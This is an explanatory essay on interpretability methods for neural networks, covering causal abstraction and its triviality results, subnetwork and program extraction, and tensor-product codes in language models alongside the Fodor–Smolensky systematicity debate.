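Causal abstraction is a framework for comparing a network with a whole algorithm. The algorithm describes the network in this sense if corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The network receives two pairs of objects and must decide whether the same relation holds within both. The answer is yes for two triangles and two smiling faces, since both pairs match, and also for a triangle with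 a square and a smiling face with a frowning one, since both pairs differ.

One algorithm for the task uses two intermediate variables:

- *A* records whether the first two objects are the same.
- *B* records whether the last two objects are the same.
- The output is yes if *A* and *B* agree.

To test whether a network works this way, a researcher runs it on two triangles and two smiling faces, then on an input whose first pair differs. They copy the part of the activations thought to hold *A* from the second run into the first. In the algorithm, this swap would change *A* to "different" and leave *B* as "same", so the answer would change from yes to no. If the network works this way, its answer should change too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

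The hard part is finding what holds *A*. In 2024 Geiger and others could not assign *A* and *B* to separate groups of units in a trained network, but they could separate them after rotating the activation space. Distributed alignment search automates this step. It trains a matching function to convert the activations into new coordinates, in which swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The function must be reversible so that the researcher can convert the altered coordinates back into activations and let the network continue running.

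*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions alone does not establish where each variable is in the network. Locating the variables also requires a condition that assigns each one its own part of the network. Someone who wants to edit one step of a plan needs this stronger match.

A more serious problem concerns the matching function. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the function may be arbitrarily complex, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm for its task. The proof has five assumptions:

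1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, though they allow that some can fail. The result has a simple explanation. If every input has its own activation vector, a sufficiently complex matching function can identify the input from that vector, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and set the activations to values that produce that output. The matching function then implements the algorithm, and the network only converts the activations into the output.

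In their experiments, they went further than the theorem and found matches in networks that could not do the task. They used language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). In a typical test, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. With a complex matching function, however, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect for models of every size before any training. Those matches cannot reflect anything the models had learned, because their weights were still random.

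Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that if computation is defined loosely, the claim that a physical system carries out a given program is trivial. Requiring the system to also respond correctly to interventions was meant to prevent this, but Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that it does not if any matching function is allowed.

### Which limits make a match informative

The usual remedy is to allow only linear matching functions. In the experiments with names, this gave a more believable result. The match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's success at the task. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to see this as support for linear representations, but said they could not justify the intuition formally. They object to a general linear limit because it would hide the non-linear codes that some networks have. In the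 task with pairs of objects, the linear match got worse in the third layer of a small network, while a more complex function matched almost perfectly in all three layers, so whether the third layer "contains" the variables depends on which functions are allowed.

Geiger and colleagues respond differently. They accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that can be matched to it, because the match gives a researcher control over the network's outputs. But they deny that every such match explains the network. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, if a child compares shapes and faces by the algorithm above, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed at the same task with arrows.

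Generalisation seems a better criterion than linearity because it does not restrict in advance the format the network may use. It also exposes some spurious matches. Sutter and colleagues found that a complex matching function had low accuracy on sentences with names it had not been fitted on. But the same kind of function did well on new sentences with familiar names, so how strict the criterion is depends on which test inputs the researcher chooses.

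Even allowing only linear matching functions may be too permissive. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that a linear function can connect two directions that the network keeps apart, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. In the robot example, suppose the key is on the left and the instruction is to leave the door shut, so the activations are [−1, −1]. We can build a linear matching function so that copying in the instruction "open the door" changes the second entry from −1 to 1 and also adds twice that change to the first entry. The activations become [3, 1], and the robot turns right. The instruction now appears to control the robot's direction, although the network never connected the two.

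To show that this happens in practice, the researchers chose a rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, a pure rotation had a limited effect. A slightly more flexible linear function produced swaps in which the subject's gender strongly influenced whether the verb was singular or plural.

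They then tested a more plausible variable, the carried one in addition, in Llama 3.1 8B. The model normally answers 91 to 27 + 64, and copying in "no carry" from another sum should make it answer 81. Such swaps worked, but removing the two directions involved only reduced the model's accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so they were hardly necessary for addition. The researchers note that the model might have compensated for the loss, but the geometry also suggested that the carry variable wasn't genuine. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, whereas the two directions could be aligned for a genuine variable, subject-verb agreement in number.

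If a researcher replaces "fetch the key" with "fetch the rope" in a planning network and the behaviour changes accordingly, they should therefore also remove the supposed representation and see whether planning suffers.

### Subnetworks for parts of a task

Another approach is to look for structure in the weights. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) tested whether a network that had learned a two-part rule contained a separate subnetwork for each part. In one task, a network was given four images, each containing two shapes. In three, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to pick out the fourth. A network might learn "inside" and "touching" separately, or it might compare each image with a stored template of the whole arrangement.

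After training, the researchers froze the weights and searched for a small subnetwork that could compute "inside" on its own, by training a mask that selects which weights to keep and which to switch off. If the network had separate parts, this subnetwork should do better on images that differed in "inside" than on images that differed in "touching". With the subnetwork deleted, the rest of the network should do better on the "touching" images.

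Many of the networks showed this pattern, including small language models trained on grammatical agreement, but the results were uneven. In image networks that had learned a rule about number and contact, a small, separable subnetwork handled contact, while the processing of number was more diffuse. Some results did not differ significantly from those for networks with random weights, so the search for a mask can partly create the division it is meant to find, as a complex matching function can. Pretraining (general training before the specific task) made the language models more consistently modular, but not the image networks.

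At the time, this was useful evidence against the view that networks only match inputs to templates. It is weaker evidence for a language of thought, because the researchers had to specify the two parts in advance, and separate machinery for "inside" and "touching" might not combine with anything else. They did not establish how such modularity relates to success on new combinations.

### Good performance with disorderly internals

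Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that researchers should not expect orderly structure just because a network performs well. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training tends to produce representations with two faults. A representation is fractured if the network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept, such as separate mechanisms for counting bricks and apples. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other, so that, for example, changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background.

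Their main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture by computing the colour of every pixel from its position. On the website Picbreeder, people bred such networks by repeatedly choosing the pictures they found most interesting, and one line of breeding led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. The trained network's skull looked the same as the bred one.

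Each network's only input is a position, so each unit's activations can be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appeared early and persisted through the layers. The trained network had irregular patterns and no symmetry before its final layer. The researchers then varied single weights. In the bred network, some of these changes adjusted the width of the mouth or made the skull wink, while the rest of the skull stayed recognisable. In the trained network, the changes produced meaningless distortions. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point, in causal terms, that two representations can match on all observed behaviour and still differ under intervention.

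Kumar and colleagues doubt that a rotation, like the one that revealed *A* and *B* in the matching experiments, would make the trained network look orderly, because the patterns contain so much fine detail unrelated to a skull. The disorder also remained when they tried another set of coordinates, and when they changed the weights in random directions so that the choice of coordinates would not matter.

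It is less clear that the skull network represents networks in general, because it learned a single picture and never had to rely on symmetry to predict something it had not seen. The direct evidence about language models is thin. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got a similar sum about chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. Kumar and colleagues concede that such failures are harder to find in newer models, and suggest that the disorder may persist internally. That is possible, but it means better behaviour cannot count against the hypothesis, and only internal evidence can settle it.

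Some of that evidence comes from a follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes two of Kumar's co-authors. The team trained small transformers on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around. One transformer, trained with an ordinary penalty on large weights, fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve unseen problems. Regular patterns formed gradually in its activations during that time. Conventional training can therefore produce such patterns, at least when the task requires generalisation. Adding a second network that rewarded regular activations made the transition to solving unseen problems about 12 times faster in a typical pair of runs.

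Sheppard and colleagues also mention Cammarata's 2026 suggestion that networks' representations may be easier to understand than researchers originally thought. Even if that is right, a representation can be easy to understand and still be fractured. For example, a network could have one simple mechanism for counting bricks and a separate one for counting apples.

### Extracting finite-state machines

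If a network's internals are orderly enough, we may be able to describe them as a machine or a program. The simplest such description is a finite-state machine, also called a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the input symbol. For example, a machine that tracks whether it has read an odd or even number of ones needs only two states.

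Researchers have mostly extracted such machines from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an activation vector after each symbol. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simple procedure for this. The researcher feeds in sequences, treats the activation vector after each sequence as a state, and records which state each possible next symbol leads to. Sequences that produce the same vector share a state, because the network will respond identically to any symbols that follow.

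In principle, a finite automaton can be extracted from any recurrent network with limited numerical precision. According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), a recurrent network whose vector has *D* entries of *k* bits each is equivalent to a finite automaton with 2^(*kD*) states. Two entries of 8 bits give 65,536 states. A hundred entries of 16 bits give 2^1600, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Extraction is therefore useful only if an automaton with far fewer states can reproduce the network's behaviour.

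Practical methods approximate the network with a small automaton. Some group similar activation vectors into one state. Others are based on Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which learns an automaton by checking whether particular strings are acceptable and then searching for counterexamples to the automaton it has proposed. Weiss and others applied this approach to recurrent networks in 2018, and Barbot and others extended it in 2021 to grammars that allow nesting, such as brackets within brackets. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) continues this line of work. An automaton learned only from a network's outputs might replace the network without revealing how the network works.

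The same methods could in principle apply to a recurrent policy, a recurrent network that chooses an agent's actions, with the agent's observations as input symbols and its actions as outputs. But observations are often images or lists of measurements, which don't form a small alphabet. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) developed a method for very large or infinite alphabets, including vectors of numbers. However, they compared it with earlier methods on networks trained on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of very simple formal languages that are very different from planning tasks.

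### Extracting short programs

For transformers, the most direct results come from *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026). RASP is a programming language whose operations, like a transformer's, select positions in a sequence, combine information from them, and transform the result at each position. Researchers could already compile a RASP program into a transformer, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes. Huang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from transformers trained in the ordinary way to RASP programs.

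Huang and colleagues' method first rewrites the transformer as an equivalent program with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the layers. This requires replacing the operation that rescales the activations with a simpler linear one. The resulting program is usually enormous. The method then deletes the parts that have little effect on the output and tries to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations, such as "select the matching symbol". They counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the transformer's response on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

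For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first step produced a program of 16,201,616 lines. The second step reduced it to three lines that count the characters and output the one with the highest count. Another program copies a string in which no symbol repeats by finding where the current symbol occurred before and outputting the symbol that came after it. Researchers had already suggested this mechanism, but the procedure recovered it automatically.

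The transformers had one to four layers and vectors of up to a few hundred entries. They were trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, some of the transformers handled the longer inputs, and Huang and colleagues could extract programs from them. On three other tasks, no transformer handled the longer inputs, and extraction failed. The results were less consistent for formal languages, where extraction succeeded for 9 of the 14 languages on which a transformer handled longer inputs and for none of the 3 on which it did not.

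These results make Kumar and colleagues' worry more specific. Transformers of similar size differed greatly in how orderly they were, but the disorder usually showed in their behaviour on longer inputs. The five exceptions may generalise without a short program, or the method may have missed their programs. Even a successfully extracted program may be wrong on up to one input in ten, which matters if it describes a plan and those inputs are the dangerous ones.

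Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be expressed as a simple program, because its training data is so varied. They find it more plausible that these models contain short programs for particular tasks. The copying mechanism is an example, since other researchers have found the same pattern in large language models.

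## Binding fillers to roles: tensor products in trained networks

To copy a list, a network has to keep track of which item is in which position. Simply adding the items' vectors loses that information, which is the binding problem. If "cats" is [1, 2], "dogs" is [3, 1] and we leave out "chase", then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both have the sum [4, 3]. The same problem arises with "4 − 7" and "7 − 4", and with "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P".

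A network could avoid the problem by using an unrelated vector for each pairing, such as one for cats as subject and another for cats as object. But this would take many vectors, with 300 nouns in five list positions needing 1,500. The pairings would also have no constituents in common.

### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, offered a solution in 1990. Each filler and each role has its own vector, and multiplying the two binds the filler to the role. The multiplication is a tensor product, written ⊗. It multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and arranges the results in a grid. Let the vector for "subject" be [1, 1] and the vector for "object" be [1, −1]. The bindings for "cats chase dogs" are then:

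cats ⊗ subject = [1 × 1, 1 × 1], [2 × 1, 2 × 1] = [1, 1], [2, 2]

dogs ⊗ object = [3 × 1, 3 × −1], [1 × 1, 1 × −1] = [3, −3], [1, −1]

Each pair of square brackets is one row of a grid. Adding the two grids entry by entry gives the tensor product representation (TPR) of the sentence:

[1 + 3, 1 − 3], [2 + 1, 2 − 1] = [4, −2], [3, 1]

The same steps for "dogs chase cats" give [4, 2], [3, −1], so the two sentences no longer have the same code.

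We can also recover the parts. To find the subject of the first sentence, we multiply each row by the vector for "subject", entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by 2, which is the sum we get by multiplying the role vector by itself. The first row gives (4 × 1 − 2 × 1) / 2 = 1 and the second gives (3 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 2, so we get [1, 2], the vector for "cats". The same steps with the vector for "object" give [3, 1], the vector for "dogs".

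A linear probe can carry out this procedure, called unbinding. It is exact here because the two role vectors are at right angles, but a slightly different calculation works whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors of two numbers can meet that condition for only two roles, so adding a role for the verb would require longer vectors. When there are more roles than numbers in each role vector, unbinding is only approximate, but it can still be accurate.

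A real network stores its activations as a list and not as a grid, and the length of the list may not suit any grid. McCoy and colleagues therefore use a more flexible formula:

*h* = *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + … + *f*ₙ ⊗ *r*ₙ) + *b*

Here each *f* is a filler vector and each *r* is its role vector. *W* is a table of weights that converts the summed grid into a list of the right length, and *b* is a constant vector. *W* can also stretch and rotate the code, which changes all the numbers but usually preserves the structure, much as converting heights from metres to feet doesn't change who is taller. A person would probably see no pattern in the resulting list, but later layers could easily undo the transformation.

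### Fitting the formula to a network

Smolensky put tensor products forward as a way to design networks, although he also raised the possibility that networks might learn to produce them. McCoy and colleagues test whether ordinary networks do so, with a method called DISCOVER (for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations"):

1. Record the vector that the network computes for each of many inputs.
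2. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to every element of an input.
3. Train the formula to reproduce the recorded vectors as closely as possible. Training adjusts only the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b*.
4. Put the formula's vectors in place of the network's own on new inputs, let the rest of the network run, and count how often its whole output is correct. This share is the approximation accuracy.

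The choice of role scheme is where the researcher's hypothesis comes in. For the letter M in the list Q M Z C, five possible schemes give these roles:

| Role scheme | Role of M |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second |
| Right-to-left | third from the end |
| Bidirectional | second from the start and third from the end |
| Wickelroles | between Q and Z |
| Bag of words | present |

The last scheme gives every letter the same role, so it tests whether the network needs any structure at all. (Wickelroles take their name from the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren.)

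McCoy and colleagues first tried the method on ten small recurrent networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters. One part of each network encodes the list as a single vector, and another produces the output from that vector. With bidirectional roles, the approximation accuracy was at least 99.98 per cent for all ten networks. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, which makes sense for a network that has to start from the end of the list. Left-to-right roles did poorly.

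That failure shows that the formula can't fit just any set of vectors. With left-to-right roles, for instance, the code for Q M Z, minus the code for Q S, plus the code for V S, has to equal the code for V M Z. A recurrent network's design doesn't force its vectors to satisfy such equations.

### Earlier results with recurrent networks

Before the method was used on large language models, *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) applied it to networks that read and then repeated a sequence of digits. Bidirectional roles gave an accuracy above 0.99 for networks that read from left to right. For networks that processed the digits as a tree, only roles based on positions in the tree worked. No role scheme fitted a third design, which read in both directions, but this design was also the least accurate at the task (0.834).

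The results for ordinary English were discouraging. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues examined four sentence encoders of the time, trained on tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. A bag of words approximated most of them about as well as any structured scheme. The researchers suggested that the encoders held a bag of words plus some incomplete information about structure, and that their training tasks had not required more.

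In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to assign the roles, so they didn't have to guess them. They studied a recurrent network that had learned SCAN, the test of translating commands into actions. Their best hand-made scheme reached 44 per cent accuracy, while the learned scheme reached 94.83 per cent. They could also interpret the learned roles. Role 30 was assigned only to the word "and", and role 17 appeared only in commands that contained "after". Rules they wrote by hand predicted the roles exactly for 98.7 per cent of test commands.

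Of the codes that researchers have analysed in this way, the SCAN vectors are perhaps the closest to plans, because the network produces a whole sequence of actions from a single vector. But the fillers were the words of the command, such as "twice", not the actions, so the vector may be better described as a stored instruction than as a plan.

### Lists, full stops and six tasks

McCoy and colleagues extended the experiments to four types of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends, which turns Q M Z V R into Q R M V Z. They trained ten networks for each combination. Bidirectional roles had an average accuracy above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve combinations and 0.973 in the other. They were more accurate than Wickelroles in every combination, even though there were only 21 bidirectional roles and 729 Wickelroles, so the good fits can't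 be due just to a large number of adjustable parameters. For networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, which doesn't require knowing the original order, a bag of words gave a reasonably good approximation. These networks seem to learn structured codes mostly when the task requires them.

In a large language model, a token's vectors can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so the full stop is the first token whose vectors can hold information about the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues analysed full stops in seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b, at five layers of each. To measure the formula's accuracy, they trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the preceding words from the full stop's vector, then gave it the formula's vectors instead.

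For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the formula with roles for subject, verb and object gave perfect reconstructions in every model. For lists of three to five nouns, bidirectional roles did about as well as the models' own vectors. Bidirectional roles also did much better than a scheme in which each noun's role was the noun before it, even though that scheme had 301 roles rather than 12.

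For more complicated sentences, with subordinate clauses and passives, roles based on word order unexpectedly fitted the representations at the full stops much better than roles based on syntax. Word-order roles still worked best when the researchers trained new transformers to output a diagram of the sentence's grammar, so the result was not just because the separate transformer had to output the words in order. Such a code could mislead someone trying to read a plan from it. In "Before opening the door, fetch the key", the first action mentioned is carried out second, so a researcher who took the order of the roles for the order of the steps would get the plan backwards.

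These experiments also don't show whether the language models use the code, since only the separate transformer had to read it. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI language model with public weights, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, and three ways of rewriting sentences. They replaced the model's vectors at all 25 layers for nearly the whole input, keeping the originals only for the instructions and examples that were the same every time. The model then answered from the replacements.

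The best role scheme was specific to each task and treated every token's vector as a record of that token and everything before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" would contain "spy" in a role that means roughly "subject noun, as represented at the object noun". With this scheme, the model's average accuracy with the replacements stayed within 2.36 per cent of its usual accuracy, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse, so the vectors evidently combine several bindings.

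This is strong evidence that the formula captures what the model needs for these tasks, because replacing a vector deletes everything in it that doesn't fit the formula. The evidence that the roles are grammatical is weaker, because in the three language tasks, bidirectional roles did nearly as well as grammatical ones, and there were fewer of them.

### Editing one constituent

If a code is a sum of bindings, a researcher should be able to change one binding without changing the others. Soulos and colleagues called this constituent surgery. They took the SCAN network's vector for "jump opposite left", subtracted the binding for "opposite" and added the binding for "around". The network's output changed from two left turns followed by a jump to alternating turns and jumps, which is correct for "jump around left". Several such edits in a row also usually had the expected effect.

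McCoy and colleagues made similar edits to their new networks. To change the third letter of Q M Z from Z to U, for example, they computed

*h*(Q M Z) − *W*(Z ⊗ third) + *W*(U ⊗ third)

and gave the result to the part of the network that produces the output. Edits like this worked almost perfectly in the networks trained on letters. They also worked well on the full stops of the language models.

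McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit in GPT-OSS, and these succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time on average. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the model's answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type had the right effect 97.8 per cent of the time. In the Python task, edits to which function the code called succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and edits to which list it used succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

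Other edits kept the filler and changed its role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as though it had read about polite economists. When the model rewrote sentences in the present tense, moving an adjective worked 98 per cent of the time. Moving a whole relative clause worked 95.8 per cent of the time, even when a verb in the model's answer had to change from singular to plural to agree with a different noun.

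Word-order roles had also fitted GPT-OSS fairly well, so these edits might only have moved words to new positions in the sentence. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that changed word order in the same way but grammar in different ways. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" from fifth to eighth place makes it describe the object, "librarian". In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move takes "popular" away from the object, "tutor", and attaches it to a noun in the phrase modifying the object. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence would work on the other. Edits succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time on the sentences they were designed for, but between 0 and 61 per cent of the time on mismatched ones. The model's encoding for these tasks therefore depends on grammatical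 structure, although the success of some mismatched edits suggests that word order also has some influence.

The edits also showed where the network stores fillers and roles. Changing a filler usually worked almost as well when the researchers edited only the word's own vectors, but changing a role worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors of later words. If networks represent plans similarly, replacing the key with a rope might require a change in one place, but reversing the order of two steps would require changes in many.

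Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that an edit can have the predicted effect even when the explanation behind it is wrong. DISCOVER is less prone to this problem than methods trained to make interventions succeed, because it learns its vectors only by reproducing activations. Its edits therefore test a prediction that it wasn't trained to get right.

All of these edits changed the model's representation of something it had read. They don't show that a model represents its own future actions in the same format.

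### Combinations withheld from the analysis

The results so far don't rule out that a network uses an unrelated vector for each pairing. If *W* and the vectors for fillers and roles are large enough, the formula can fit such a network well by assigning a separate code to every pairing. To demonstrate this, McCoy and colleagues built two networks whose structure they knew in advance. One encoded lists with true tensor products, and the other used a random vector for every combination of letter and position. DISCOVER approximated both networks well on pairings it had been trained on. On new pairings, it approximated the first well but failed completely on the second.

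They then applied the same test to the trained networks. For example, they trained the formula only on lists that never had A in first place, C in third or D in fourth, and tested it on A M C D Q W. If the network coded each pairing of letter and place separately, this training would give no information about the three withheld pairings. At best, the formula would place M, Q and W correctly and put A, C and D in the remaining places at random. Three letters can fill three places in 3! = 6 ways, so the whole list would be right one time in six. With *n* withheld pairings, the chance is 1/*n*!, which is 1 in 24 for four and 1 in 120 for five.

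When the lists contained more of the withheld pairings, every type of network trained on letters did well above this baseline except the standard transformer trained to interleave letters. Results for the full stops were also above the baseline in all seven language models, except in the first layer of some of them, as were GPT-OSS's results on five of its six tasks. These networks must code a filler in much the same way whatever its role, because otherwise the formula could not have predicted the codes for the withheld pairings. This corresponds to role-filler independence in Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum's list of properties of a language of thought.

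For the full stops, the result depended on a penalty that McCoy and colleagues added to the training to discourage the formula from using more dimensions than it needs. In the three language models where they compared the two versions, accuracy on sentences with withheld pairings was between 0.86 and 0.90 with the penalty and zero without it. This does not undermine the result, because the penalty affects only the formula and could not have made the network's codes for unseen pairings predictable if they weren't already. The failure without the penalty does mean that a regular code can be present and still be easy to miss.

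Arithmetic was the exception in GPT-OSS. On the problems that the researchers used to choose the strength of the penalty, which had two withheld pairings each, accuracy rose from 0.08 to only 0.43, while guessing could have achieved 0.5. The model may start calculating as it reads, so that a number it is about to multiply has a different kind of code from a number it is about to add. Arithmetic edits had worked 97.8 per cent of the time, but they used pairings that the formula had been trained on, so successful edits do not by themselves show that a code is systematic.

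### When the formula beats the original

One result for full stops seems paradoxical. McCoy and colleagues trained the separate transformer to reconstruct complicated sentences from a language model's own vectors. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 71 per cent of the sentences exactly from those vectors, but 96 per cent from the formula's imitations of them, which it had never been trained on. The imitations also improved accuracy for other models, often by a large margin.

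McCoy and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model's vectors are imperfect tensor products. The separate transformer learns to rely on the tensor product structure because the vectors share it, but it makes mistakes when a particular vector departs from the pattern. The formula's vectors have the same structure without the departures, so they are easier to read. The researchers take this as support for limitivism, the view that networks closely approximate symbol systems without exactly being them. An eliminativist would have trouble explaining why an idealised symbolic code works so well, while an implementationalist would expect the model's own code to be just as clean. The edits to GPT-OSS also support this view, since a true symbol system should respond correctly to all of them, and GPT-OSS did so for only 90.3 per cent.

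This is a plausible reading, but the rise to 96 per cent does not show that the language model retained that much, because the formula receives the actual words of the sentence. If the model had stored "polite" only faintly in one vector, the formula would still add the binding for "polite" at its usual strength. The departures may also be useful. A full stop's vector has to help the model predict what comes next, so some of what seems like noise when a network reconstructs sentences could be information for that prediction. McCoy and colleagues think such departures may help networks combine strict rules with the fuzzier, statistical side of language.

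DISCOVER's success also doesn't prove the exact structure of the codes, because it can succeed with a role scheme that contains more information than the network encodes. Bidirectional roles, for example, will always fit a network that uses only left-to-right positions. Many other proposals for binding by multiplication are special cases of the same formula, so a good fit doesn't distinguish between them. Researchers supply the role schemes for language models by hand, so they can miss a scheme that nobody has thought of. Soulos and colleagues showed that a network can learn the roles instead, but only for inputs encoded as a single vector.

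No one yet knows how networks produce these codes, which makes it hard to predict when a network will have them. Ordinary networks usually have no operation that computes a tensor product, and DISCOVER describes only the finished vectors. The inputs in these experiments also came from fixed templates and narrow tasks that a simple symbolic program could perform perfectly, unlike much of what language models do and probably much of what they would plan.

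### Whether the parts can be causes

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted 1991), Fodor and McLaughlin argued that tensor products could not explain systematic thought, long before anyone had found them in trained networks. They presented Smolensky's proposal as an attempt to escape Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma and raised three main objections to it.

The most important objection concerns causation. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, traces it to Fodor and McLaughlin's definition of a classical constituent, which has to be present whenever the whole is. The code for "cats chase dogs" in the example above is the sum [4, −2], [3, 1], which contains neither the vector for "cats", [1, 2], nor its binding to the subject role, [1, 1], [2, 2]. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the constituents can't cause anything, because something that isn't there has no effects,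 and that mental processes therefore can't be sensitive to them.

Their second objection is that a vector can be split into parts in endlessly many ways. The grid [4, −2], [3, 1] is the sum of the two bindings, but it is also the grid [4, 0], [0, 0] plus the grid [0, −2], [3, 1]. Their third objection is that nothing about networks in general requires them to be systematic. An engineer could build one that can represent "Ann loves Bob" only if it can also represent some unrelated thought.

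The editing results bear most directly on the first objection. McCoy and colleagues subtracted the binding for one constituent and added the binding for another, and the network's behaviour usually changed as it should if the constituent had been replaced. If a cause is something one can change in order to change its effect, as a common view holds, this is good evidence that the constituents are causes. Similarly, a push to the north-east has an eastward component that can carry a ball across a line to the east, even though nobody pushed the ball east separately.

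An edit may alter every number in the vector, so Fodor could still reply, correctly, that the network responded to a new whole. But that doesn't explain why the effects were so regular, or why vectors learned from some sentences predicted the effects of edits to others. The obvious explanation is that later parts of the network separate the bindings, as unbinding does in the example. This hasn't been shown directly, and McCoy and colleagues leave how networks process the codes to future work.

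The experiments also help with the second objection, that a vector can be divided in endless ways. Most divisions would not predict the code for an unseen combination, or let anyone change one word without changing the rest of the sentence. Guarini (1996) gave an earlier reply in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*. He argued that a classical system can divide "Jack loves Jill" into three words, and not into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", only because of how it is built, and that a network can also be built to divide its vectors correctly. His argument concerns what is possible in principle, whereas DISCOVER provides evidence about which division a trained network uses.

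The third objection still holds, but it matters less here. Guarini answers that a network built to bind by tensor products must be systematic, since any filler it has can go into any role. This answer doesn't help much with ordinary networks, which can learn a separate code for every pairing of filler and role. If they learn a regular code instead, their training must be at least part of the reason, so the experiments can't show why all thinkers must be systematic.

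Neither side conceded. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor complained that Smolensky's vectors encode classical trees whose structure is supposed to explain thought "acausally", and compared this to the offer of a free lunch. Aydede (1997) thought that both sides had misunderstood the issue. In his view, a language of thought needs representations with combinatorial structure and processes that respond to that structure, and whether the parts are physically present is an implementation detail. If he is right, a network that meets both conditions with tensor products has a language of thought of an unexpected kind. He left open whether any network could meet them, because nobody then knew whether processes could be sensitive to parts that were not explicitly present. The edits to GPT-OSS suggest that they can, at least approximately.

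### Regular codes without regular behaviour

Networks have often failed tests of new combinations, which is puzzling if they combine fillers and roles so systematically. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, in which networks learned to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. A network with independent codes for "hedgehog" and "object" should apparently have handled the new combination correctly.

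The answer may be that the researchers withheld the pairings from DISCOVER but not from the networks, which could have learned them. The results therefore show that the networks' codes for familiar combinations follow a regular pattern, but not that a network would extend the pattern to a combination new to it.

McCoy and colleagues illustrate the difference with word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns one vector for each word in its vocabulary. It became famous for vector arithmetic in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". Later researchers questioned how well this works, but the illustration assumes that it does. The program is a lookup table, and nothing in its design relates one entry to another. The pattern exists only because of how training adjusted each vector. If the training text had never included "queen", training would not have adjusted its vector,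 and the equation would fail. The program has no way to calculate where "queen" ought to be from the other three vectors, although a researcher could.

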